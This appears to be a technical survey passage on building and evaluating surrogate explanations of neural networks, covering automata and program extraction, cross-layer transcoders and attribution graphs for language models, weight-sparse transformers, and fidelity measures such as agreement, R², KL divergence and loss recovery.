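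The method also found mistakes in networks with perfect scores on their training and test strings. Each of these extractions ran for 400 seconds without finishing.

| Intended language | Training and test strings | States in last automaton | A string the network wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 and 2,000 | 134 | 25.net |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats and letters allowed | 20,000 and 2,000 | 118 | aca11 |
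| Lists in the JSON data format, without nesting | 20,000 and 2,000 | 441 | a list with no closing bracket |

The first wrongly accepted email address took less than five seconds to find, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds. But the 134-state automaton was nearly useless as a surrogate because its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

For the digit network, L* took 9.5 seconds to propose the automaton for the intended language, which needs only seven states. The search took another 85 seconds to find the counterexample aca11. A later automaton with 118 states matched the network on all the training strings, but so did the seven-state one, because the network had made no mistakes on them. The extra 111 states therefore describe behaviour on strings outside the training set. Someone looking for faults would probably learn more from the list of counterexamples than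 from the larger automaton.

Some languages have no exact finite automaton. Recognising balanced brackets, for example, requires counting to any depth, which an automaton with finitely many states cannot do. For a GRU trained on this language, L* produced a series of automata that were correct to increasing depths, reaching eight levels in 400 seconds. When random sampling replaced the hidden-state comparison, the automata were correct to only two levels. The comparison also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, even though the GRU had classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly.

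L* handles noise poorly. If a network has not learned a simple rule, each irregularity can add states to the extracted automaton, and extraction becomes very slow. Weiss and colleagues report that this happened whenever a network had failed to generalise.

### Choosing the groups in advance

Earlier methods grouped the hidden states before extraction began. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden value into q equal intervals, then followed the network's transitions between the resulting groups. They demonstrated this on networks with eight hidden values, where q = 2 gives at most 256 groups, but with 50 hidden values the same q gives up to about 10^15.

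Weiss and colleagues ran this method with q = 2 on the GRUs trained on random ten-state automata. It did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete automata it produced often had more than 60,000 states. These automata were frequently over 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but they covered almost no strings of length 1,000. With so many groups, nearly every hidden state may have had its own group, which would make the high accuracy unsurprising.

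Another approach uses k-means, which groups similar points into a chosen number of clusters. With up to 100 clusters, it produced automata that roughly handled brackets to a depth of three, and an automaton for the email network that rejected everything. Neither approach can correct a group that is too coarse. Weiss and colleagues start with one group and split it only when they find a specific string that requires it.

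*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the early work on automata as a forerunner of current research that traces computations inside language models.

### Automata from transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which process the symbols of a string in parallel and pass no hidden state from one symbol to the next. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore train an RNN to imitate the transformer's answers and its internal summary of each string, and then apply Weiss and colleagues' method to the RNN.

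Automata were extracted from BERT-type transformers trained on 16 languages. The transformers learned 11 of the languages well. For eight of these, the automata agreed with the transformers on every test string, and for the other three they agreed on 95% to 99%. The transformers did little better than chance on the remaining five languages. For four of those, agreement was only 69% to 76%. The automata shown for poorly learned languages have around 30 states.

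Zhang, Wei and Sun take the large automata as evidence that the transformer had memorised sequences. However, the intermediate RNN agreed with BERT on only 53% to 78% of strings for those four languages, so much of the complexity could come from the RNN. For the fifth language, Parity, the automaton agreed with BERT on 99.6% of strings, even though the RNN it came from agreed on only 50%. BERT may have given almost every string the same answer, which an automaton with a single state can reproduce.

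Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, argue that the RNN is unnecessary and instead group the transformer's own activations just before its output layer. They also extract Moore machines, which are automata that can use any number of different state labels instead of just "accept" and "reject".

They trained one-layer transformers on seven languages, three times each, using strings of length 32. Extraction returned the intended machine in 19 of 21 runs, usually in under 0.3 seconds. But the intended machine may not describe the trained transformer. For Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd, extraction returned the intended machine in two of three runs, although the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Near the end of strings of length 100, the extracted machines agreed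 with the transformers only half the time. The search had checked shorter strings, where the transformers were still right.

The method was more informative about transformers trained only on accepted strings. On the language of strings that contain only ones, these transformers were wrong at all of the last ten positions of the test strings, but the extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly. The machines lacked the state for strings that have already broken the rule. Such strings never appear in the accepted examples, so the transformers could not learn how to handle them.

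### Programs from transformers

A program can be shorter than an automaton because it can count instead of having a separate state for each number. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs in a version of RASP, a language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Their method has three steps:

1. Rewrite the transformer as an equivalent program, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. This requires replacing the network's normalisation steps with fixed linear ones.
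2. Remove the parts that have little effect on the output.
3. Where possible, replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple operations, such as "find the same symbol earlier in the string".

Extraction counts as successful if the program matches all of the transformer's predictions on at least 90% of the test strings. The transformers had up to four layers and were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. The test strings had up to 150. Where the transformers still worked on the longer strings, extraction succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and for nine of 14 formal languages. It failed for all six tasks and languages on which the transformers did not handle longer strings.

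One four-layer transformer found the most frequent character in a string. The first program extracted from it had 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced the program to three lines, which count each character's occurrences and choose the most common character. A four-line program for brackets nested up to four deep compares the proportions of opening and closing brackets. An automaton for the same language needs six states, one for each depth from zero to four and one for strings that have broken the rules.

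Line counts understate the complexity of some of these programs. The sorting program has a function that no standard operation could replace, so the researchers had to work out what it did from sample inputs and outputs. A line can also contain a matrix with a row and a column for every symbol, which is readable for a small alphabet but would have 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by training a special transformer that is easy to convert to code. Each attention head learns to copy one earlier value, and each small subnetwork usually combines two values. They then turn these parts into Python code by searching for formulas that match them. For the task of reporting whether the last two binary digits differ, the code simplifies to x + y − 2xy, where x and y are the two digits.

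The extracted programs scored 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method for RNNs. They also handled five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS cannot do, but their accuracy on a simulation of magnetic motion was only 0.02. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the strings get longer. The programs describe only the special transformer, not an ordinary one trained on the same task.

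None of these methods has produced an automaton or program for an entire large language model. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think a short program for a whole model is unlikely, because its training text involves many different tasks. They think it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying a string finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Other researchers have found attention heads in language models that do the same.

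## Replacing parts of a language model with sparse features

No small surrogate could cover everything a language model does, though a short program may capture how it copies a string. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and often choose the next one from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. A decision tree gives one answer per leaf, so it would need at least 50,000 leaves to output every token. Its tests would also be fragile, because a test such as "the fifth token is Paris" fails if someone adds a word to the start of the sentence.

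Researchers have therefore tried keeping the network's overall layout but replacing some of its layers with much larger parts that are mostly inactive. If only a few hundred of a million units are active on each token, and each responds to something a person can name, people can follow what the surrogate does on a given text despite its size.

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. Each of its several heads computes an attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each position takes from the earlier ones. The other block, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately using one hidden layer of neurons. Both blocks add their results to each position's list of numbers, called the residual stream. After the last layer,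 the model converts the final position's residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons.

### Cross-layer transcoders

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP neurons of two Anthropic models. Their method builds on the transcoder, a small network that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. A transcoder has a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at once. These units are trained detectors, which researchers call features.

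In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ'≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ'→ℓ} a^{ℓ'}.

The encoder W_enc computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each feature. JumpReLU leaves the sum unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise returns 0. The decoder W_dec determines what each active feature adds to the output.

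The four-input network has a transcoder with two features, where h1 + h2 is treated as the MLP output and the constant −0.5 is added afterwards. One feature computes x1 + x2 and the other computes x3 + x4, both with a threshold of 1.5 and a decoder weight of 0.5. When x1 and x2 are both 1, the first feature has an activation of 2 and contributes 1, which equals h1. The reconstruction is exact on all 16 binary inputs, but on (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0) the first feature contributes 0.9, while h1 is 0.8.

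Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ),

where y^ℓ is the true MLP output, W_dec,i^ℓ combines everything that feature i writes to later layers, and λ and c are constants. The first sum penalises reconstruction errors. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about λ however strong it is, and the second sum roughly counts the active features. Including the size of the decoder weights stops training from avoiding the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder to compensate.

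A cross-layer transcoder gives shorter explanations because its features can write to several layers. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in layer 1. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it may leave out steps that the original model takes.

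### How often the replacement agrees

To run the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction and leave the attention blocks unchanged. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts.

The test used only prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, where agreement would probably be higher. It also excludes the original's mistakes, so the result does not show whether the replacement reproduces them. Barez and colleagues add that the 18-layer model is small and that the test sequences were short and similar to the transcoder's training data. Matching the top token is also a stricter measure than, for example, loss recovery, which measures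 how much of the original's ability to predict text the replacement keeps.

Agreement is only 50%, despite an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, because errors accumulate across the model's 17 MLP blocks. The transcoder learned from the original model's residual stream, but in the replacement model, later features receive a stream that already contains errors from earlier layers.

### Correcting the replacement for one prompt

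To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" that matches the original exactly on that prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which they then hold fixed.
2. They also fix the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its scale under control.
3. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the reconstruction.

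For the four-input network on (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0), the error term is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The corrected output is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3, which matches the network's output. But if we keep this error term for (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 1.4 instead of 1.5, even though the transcoder was exact there without it.

The perfect match is therefore no evidence that the features are good. A transcoder with no active features would match just as well, because the error terms would supply the entire MLP output. The important measure is how much of the computation passes through features instead of error terms.

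### Attribution graphs

Fixing the attention patterns and scaling makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so it can be written as a single number. Ameisen and colleagues draw these effects as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

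A_{s→t} = a_s · Σ_{ℓ_s≤ℓ<ℓ_t} (W_dec,s^{ℓ_s→ℓ})ᵀ J_{ℓ→ℓ_t} W_enc,t.

Here a_s is the source's activation, W_dec,s is what the source writes at each layer ℓ, and W_enc,t is what the target reads. The matrix J describes how the fixed attention heads and the residual stream carry information from the source's position and layer to the target's. An edge is large when the source is strongly active and what it writes, after passing through J, aligns with W_enc,t. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

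For the input (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0), the edges from x1 and x2 to the first feature each have a weight of 0.9, so the feature's activation is 1.8. The feature's edge to the output has a weight of 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the error term's edge has a weight of −0.1.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the graph for "36+59=" shows several calculations running in parallel. One path combines the final digits 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and the paths together lead to 95.

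The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the graph's completeness by about 20%. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from tokens and features instead of error terms, weighted by each node's influence on the output. One graph had a completeness of 0.70 when pruned to 55 nodes and 0.87 when pruned to 236.

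Some graphs explain very little. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but does not show why the model attended to it, because the attention patterns are fixed. When a request for malware was disguised with strange capitalisation and spelling, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

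*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the attention problem by further training GPT-2, an older language model, until most of its attention weights are zero. After this training, accounting for 90% of the attention's effect on links between features required 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. These figures apply to the retrained GPT-2, not the original.

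### What plays g1 and g2

Definition 3 fits most easily when f is a single MLP block and an ordinary transcoder replaces it. The encoder is g2, because it turns the block's input into feature activations, and the decoder is g1. The decoder only computes weighted sums, so a person can follow it once the features have names.

But the condition a1 ≤ s1 fails because there are more features than inputs. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Each MLP block takes 4,096 numbers per token, but the transcoder has 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.2 million in total. Only 360 of these are active on any one token. The number of active features is a better guide than a1 to the work of studying a single token, but checking the whole surrogate still requires naming all 1.2 million features.

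For the whole language model, g2 can split the text into tokens, and g1 is then the entire replacement model. This is a global model explanation because the same g1 and g2 cover every prompt, so the number of inputs is no longer a problem. But g1 is far too large to read, and it still contains the original attention blocks.

The local replacement model explains the original model on only one prompt, so it is not a global model explanation. Its error terms and attention patterns come from running the original on that prompt, so every prompt needs its own surrogate, as with LIME. Local replacement models cannot predict the original's answer to a new prompt, because building one for that prompt requires running the original on it first.

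Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. The direct weight between two features measures how well the output of one matches the input of the other, and it does not depend on the prompt. Features that are never active together can have large weights between them, which don't affect the model's behaviour but make the relevant connections harder to find. Adjusting the weights for how often features are active together made many more connections interpretable, but it also gave prominence to some extremely small weights and handled inhibition poorly.

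The approach worked better on a limited range of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections in Haiku made sense. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for answers ending in 5. Even for this narrow task, the smaller 18-layer model had 2,931 features to examine.

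### Training costs and newer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder can be much larger than the model it explains, because every layer's features need a separate decoder for each later layer. Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters as

(e·d²/2)(L² + 3L),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream and e is the number of features per layer divided by d. For Qwen3-8B-Base, L = 36, d = 4,096 and e = 8, which gives about 94 billion parameters to explain a model with 8 billion.

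Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released open-source training software and used it on Llama-3.2-1B. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. Compression reduced the storage needed for the recorded activations from about 20 terabytes to around four.

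| Model explained | Features in total | Reconstruction error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 11.5% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 million | about 20–30% | Draye and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 27.1% | Zhuo and colleagues |

These errors are only roughly comparable, because each study used its own test text and a different number of active features.

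The penalty λ controls the number of active features only indirectly. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to image generators, and the same λ gave 137 to 584 active features per image token in one generator and 867 to 2,986 in another. Zhuo and colleagues avoid this by keeping exactly 360 features per token across all 36 layers, choosing those with the highest activation times the size of their decoder weights. This lets difficult layers have more features. Most layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14, while the last layer averaged fewer than one.

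The target was 360 active features, but training with the older penalty ended with 452, and 41.2% of all features had stopped activating on any input. The new method reduced that share to 3.2% and the reconstruction error from 32.2% to 27.1%. On 100 prompts, it also raised the replacement score, which is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features, from 0.589 to 0.617. About 38% of the influence therefore still involved error terms.

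Fixing the number of active features also allowed a faster implementation, which cut the time per training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds on 128 chips. At those speeds, training on the 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours instead of 111.

Making the transcoders larger would reduce their reconstruction error only slowly. In these experiments, doubling the number of features lowered the error by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features.

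### Using the original neurons

Recent results have made it less clear that trained features are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of internal parts that carry out a task. Circuits built from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLP blocks' output values, and much closer in size to those built from trained features.

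Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons worked clearly worse than transcoders, but they set weak neurons to zero and changed nothing else. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the output. On Gemma 3 4B, the neurons again did badly without this correction. With it, the replacement's next-token probabilities were closer to the original's than those of transcoder-based replacements, even though its reconstruction error was still considerably higher, so better reconstruction does not guarantee better predictions. The comparison may favour the neurons, because the linear map's training rewarded matching the original's predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct MLP outputs.

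Many transcoder features were near copies of single neurons. Two-thirds of the way through the network, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations in Gemma 3 models and 47% to 58% in Qwen 3 models. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a transcoder with a million features twice, from different random starting points. Only about 22,000 features appeared in both versions. The MLP block has a similar number of units, 20,480, if the positive and negative activations of its 10,240 neurons are counted separately.

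Transcoders are still better than neurons at finding specific concepts. For 75.6% of 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to text containing the pair, while the best neuron almost never did. Attribution graphs built from neurons also had lower replacement scores than those built from the best transcoders. Neurons seem to be a good low-compute starting point, particularly in later layers, but they do not provide the same range of named concepts.

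### Weight-sparse models and bridges

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the model held at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models that predicted code about equally well.

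The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which type it is. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the type from the second neuron.

Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and the full model made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests that the circuit is informative about them as well.

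A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret a substantial share of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

People read a weight-sparse model directly, so it is not a surrogate for another network. This approach is close to Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models from the start, but these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

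To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges. Before every attention and MLP block, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training has three goals:

- The translated activations should match the real ones in both directions.
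- If the dense model runs up to some block and the sparse model takes over, the output should match the dense model's.
- The output should also match if the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

A computation that switches from the dense model to the sparse model partway through has the form g1(g2(x)). The input map g2 is the first part of the dense model followed by the bridge, and g1 is the rest of the sparse model. The later the switch, the more of the computation is hidden in g2 instead of being in g1, where people can read it.

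Gao and colleagues tested bridges on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that began with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a value that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the probability of a colon rose less steeply. The researchers chose both values by hand, so the tests show that bridges can transfer some meaningful changes, but not that the sparse model explains the whole dense model.

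For larger models, Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by training the bridged model only on a narrow but important range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. The resulting surrogate would cover only that kind of text.

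## Measuring how often the surrogate agrees with the network

Researchers may score a surrogate by the share of its answers that match the network's, by the distance between their numerical outputs or probabilities, or by how well a replacement model still predicts text. A surrogate can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the formulas below, g(x) is the pair's prediction, g1(g2(x)).

### Labels, numbers and probabilities

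Label agreement is the fraction of n test inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same answer:

agreement = (1/n) Σ_i 1[g(x_i) = f(x_i)],

where 1[...] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. It suits people who only need to know what the network will decide, but it ignores how close each decision was.

For numerical outputs, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

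An R² of 1 means a perfect match. A surrogate that always returns the network's average output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. On the four-input network's 16 binary inputs, a rule list that returns 0.5 for yes and −0.5 for no agrees with the network on every label. Its average squared error is 1/16 and the variance of the network's output is 0.375, so the rule list's R² is only 0.83. The best linear fit, (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4)/2 − 1, has an R² of 0.67 and agrees on 14 of the 16 labels.

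A surrogate can also have a nearly perfect R² even if its labels often differ from the network's. Suppose a network outputs 100 on 10% of inputs, 1 on 45% and −1 on the other 45%, and outputs above 0 are labeled yes. A surrogate that outputs 100 on the first group and 0 on the rest has an R² of 0.999, because the large outputs account for almost all the variance, but its labels match the network's on only 55% of inputs.

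If both models output probabilities, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c ln(p_c / q_c),

where p_c and q_c are the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to answer c. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if the surrogate gives a probability of 0 to anything the network considers possible, so it cannot score a rule list that returns only definite answers. *ExplainReduce* (2025) instead uses the squared Hellinger distance, ½ Σ_c (√p_c − √q_c)², which always lies between 0 and 1.

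| Network's probability of yes | Surrogate's probability of yes | Same label? | KL divergence | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | no | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | yes | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The surrogate fails on the first row and succeeds on the second under label agreement, and the reverse is true under the other two measures. Both assessments are valid, since the mismatch in the first row matters to a patient whose treatment depends on the label, and the mismatch in the second matters to someone studying the network's confidence.

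Studies of language models often report both kinds of measure, but the choice of test text can matter more than the choice of formula. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used 50 prompts for each stage of the task it examined and found that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement for their 18-layer model did so 50% of the time, but they had removed every prompt on which the original was confidently right. The 2026 study calculates KL divergence over only the 100 highest-scoring tokens, so it misses any differences among the rest of the vocabulary.

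### Loss recovery

Researchers who replace part of a language model often measure how much of the model's ability to predict text survives. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Barez and colleagues define loss recovery as

(L_replaced − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated),

where L_ablated is the loss after removing the information in that part altogether. A score of 1 means the replacement predicts text as well as the original part, and 0 means it does no better than the ablation.

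Loss recovery depends heavily on how the researchers ablate the activations. They can set them to zero, set them to their average, or replace them with random noise that has similar statistics. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the replacement raises it to 3.5. If setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 12, loss recovery is 8.5/9, or 94%. If setting them to their average gives a loss of 5, loss recovery for the same replacement is 1.5/2, or 75%.

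*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that even very poor reconstructions can score highly against zero ablation, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a small number of active features, and the paper's largest one, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on this measure. The paper instead uses the computing power needed to train a language model with the same loss as the model running on the reconstructed activations. This scale is more meaningful, but it requires a series of models trained with different amounts of computing power.

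Loss recovery also compares the replacement's predictions with the true text instead of with the original model's predictions. A replacement that makes different mistakes can have the same loss as the original, and one that happens to predict the text better than the original gets a score above 1. KL divergence between the two models' outputs would detect the difference in both cases. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient, since small improvements in that trade-off don't reliably give better features.

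### A constant surrogate that scores 95%

Suppose a network flags 50 of 1,000 patients as high-risk. A surrogate that flags no one agrees with the network on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%, but it doesn't help identify which patients the network flags. A second surrogate flags 40 of the 50, plus 20 patients that the network does not.

| Measure | Always "no" | Second surrogate |
|---|---|---|
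| Agreement | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Agreement where the network says yes | 0% | 80.0% |
| Agreement where the network says no | 100% | 97.9% |
| Balanced agreement (the average of the previous two rows) | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| Share of the surrogate's yes answers that match the network | undefined | 66.7% |
| Skill relative to always "no" | 0 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.71 |

The two surrogates differ by only two percentage points in plain agreement, but the per-class figures show that the first never finds a flagged patient. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites earlier work that reports fidelity per class for imbalanced data. Some researchers report the precision of a single rule, which is the share of the cases the rule covers where its answer is right.

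Skill compares the surrogate's error with that of a stated baseline. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines it as

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f),

where r is the baseline and D is the average squared difference between two models' probabilities. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, D is just the rate of disagreement. The second surrogate disagrees on 3% of patients and the constant one on 5%, so its skill is 1 − 3/5 = 0.40. R² is the same formula with the network's average output as the baseline.

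Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance if each model kept its rate of yes answers but the two answered independently, and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, warns that kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if a classifier handles that class well. If the network flagged only five patients in 1,000 and the second surrogate kept its per-class rates, kappa would drop from 0.71 to 0.26.

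Balanced agreement would stay at 88.9%, but only about 16% of the surrogate's yes answers would now match the network's, because false alarms would outnumber correct flags by about five to one. Someone reading the surrogate's rule for "high risk" would therefore get a poor idea of whom the network flags. Both the per-class figures and the share of matching yes answers are worth reporting.

Even a balanced score depends on which inputs represent each class. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) explains one class of an image classifier at a time with a scorecard, which awards points for image parts such as a bus's wheels and windows. Over 20 randomly chosen classes, the scorecards' balanced agreement with the network was 98.4%. But most random images are easy to tell apart from a beagle, for example. When the other images came from related classes, agreement was 96.1% for beagles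 and 92.8% for school buses. It fell to 67% and 85%, compared with 50% for a constant answer, when they came from the five classes closest to the target in the network's output layer.

Averages can hide poor performance within a class too. Burger fitted simple surrogates around 50 points close to the boundary between a small network's two classes. Their average skill was 0.742 over the whole test neighbourhood but 0.258 within a distance of 0.3 of the point being explained. Only about 4% of the test points fell that close, so they hardly affected the overall score. These surrogates were local, but a global surrogate can also score well overall while failing on a small group of patients.

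### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate's fidelity only loosely limits how far its accuracy can differ from the network's. If a network is 92% accurate on a two-class task and a surrogate agrees with it on 90% of inputs, exactly one of the two models is right on each of the remaining inputs.

Let w be the percentage of all inputs on which they disagree and the network is wrong. The surrogate gains w points by being right on these, and loses 10 − w points on the remaining disagreements. Its accuracy is therefore

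92 − (10 − w) + w = 82 + 2w.

The network is wrong on only 8% of inputs, so w lies between 0 and 8:

- If w = 0, the surrogate copies all the network's errors and adds its own on another 10% of inputs. Its accuracy is 82%.
- If w = 8, it corrects every one of the network's errors and adds its own on 2%. Its accuracy is 98%.

The surrogate with 98% accuracy is the better classifier, but it reproduces none of the network's errors. A developer looking for those errors would learn more from the one with 82%. When the true labels are available, a simple remedy is to report agreement separately for the inputs the network gets right and those it gets wrong.

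*Faithful to What?* examines the same distinction for numerical predictions. Its linearity score, λ(f), is the R² between a network's output and the linear surrogate that fits this output best. A score near 1 means the network behaves almost like a linear model. The paper also compares the network and surrogate with a linear regression trained on the true values.

| Dataset | Linearity score | Network's R² on true values | Linear regression's R² on true values | Surrogate's R² on true values |
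|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data following x·sin(x), plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The first dataset is a check that the score works, since no straight line can follow x·sin(x) between −4 and 4. On the insurance data, the unrounded score was 0.9186, but the surrogate predicted real costs worse than a linear model that didn't use the network. In a third test on Californian house prices, the score was about 0.65 for homes in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's typical error for these homes was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network.

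The insurance result is striking, but the network seems to have had an unusual fault. The linear regression leaves 22% of the variance in costs unexplained, and the surrogate leaves 33%. Both are least-squares fits with the same inputs. If they were fitted and scored on the same people, the extra 11 points are the part of the network's error that a linear function of the inputs could predict. The network's total error is 13 points, so a linear correction would have removed most of it. If they were scored on separate test data, this calculation is approximate. A network without such a fault would probably show a much smaller gap between the regression and the surrogate.

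The paper's general point does not depend on that gap: an insurer who wants to forecast costs needs to check accuracy separately.

### How many inputs to test

Any fidelity figure from a sample is an estimate. The test inputs must be fresh, because a surrogate usually fits the inputs used to build it better than others. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of the estimate. For n independent inputs, the chance that measured agreement differs from true agreement by ε or more is at most

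2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). For ε = 0.01, n is 3.6889/0.0002, or about 18,445 inputs. It falls to 738 for an error of up to five percentage points and rises to about 1.8 million for an error of up to 0.1 points.

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true agreement is, so it often requires more inputs than necessary. If agreement is around 95%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of error of one percentage point with about 1,825 inputs.

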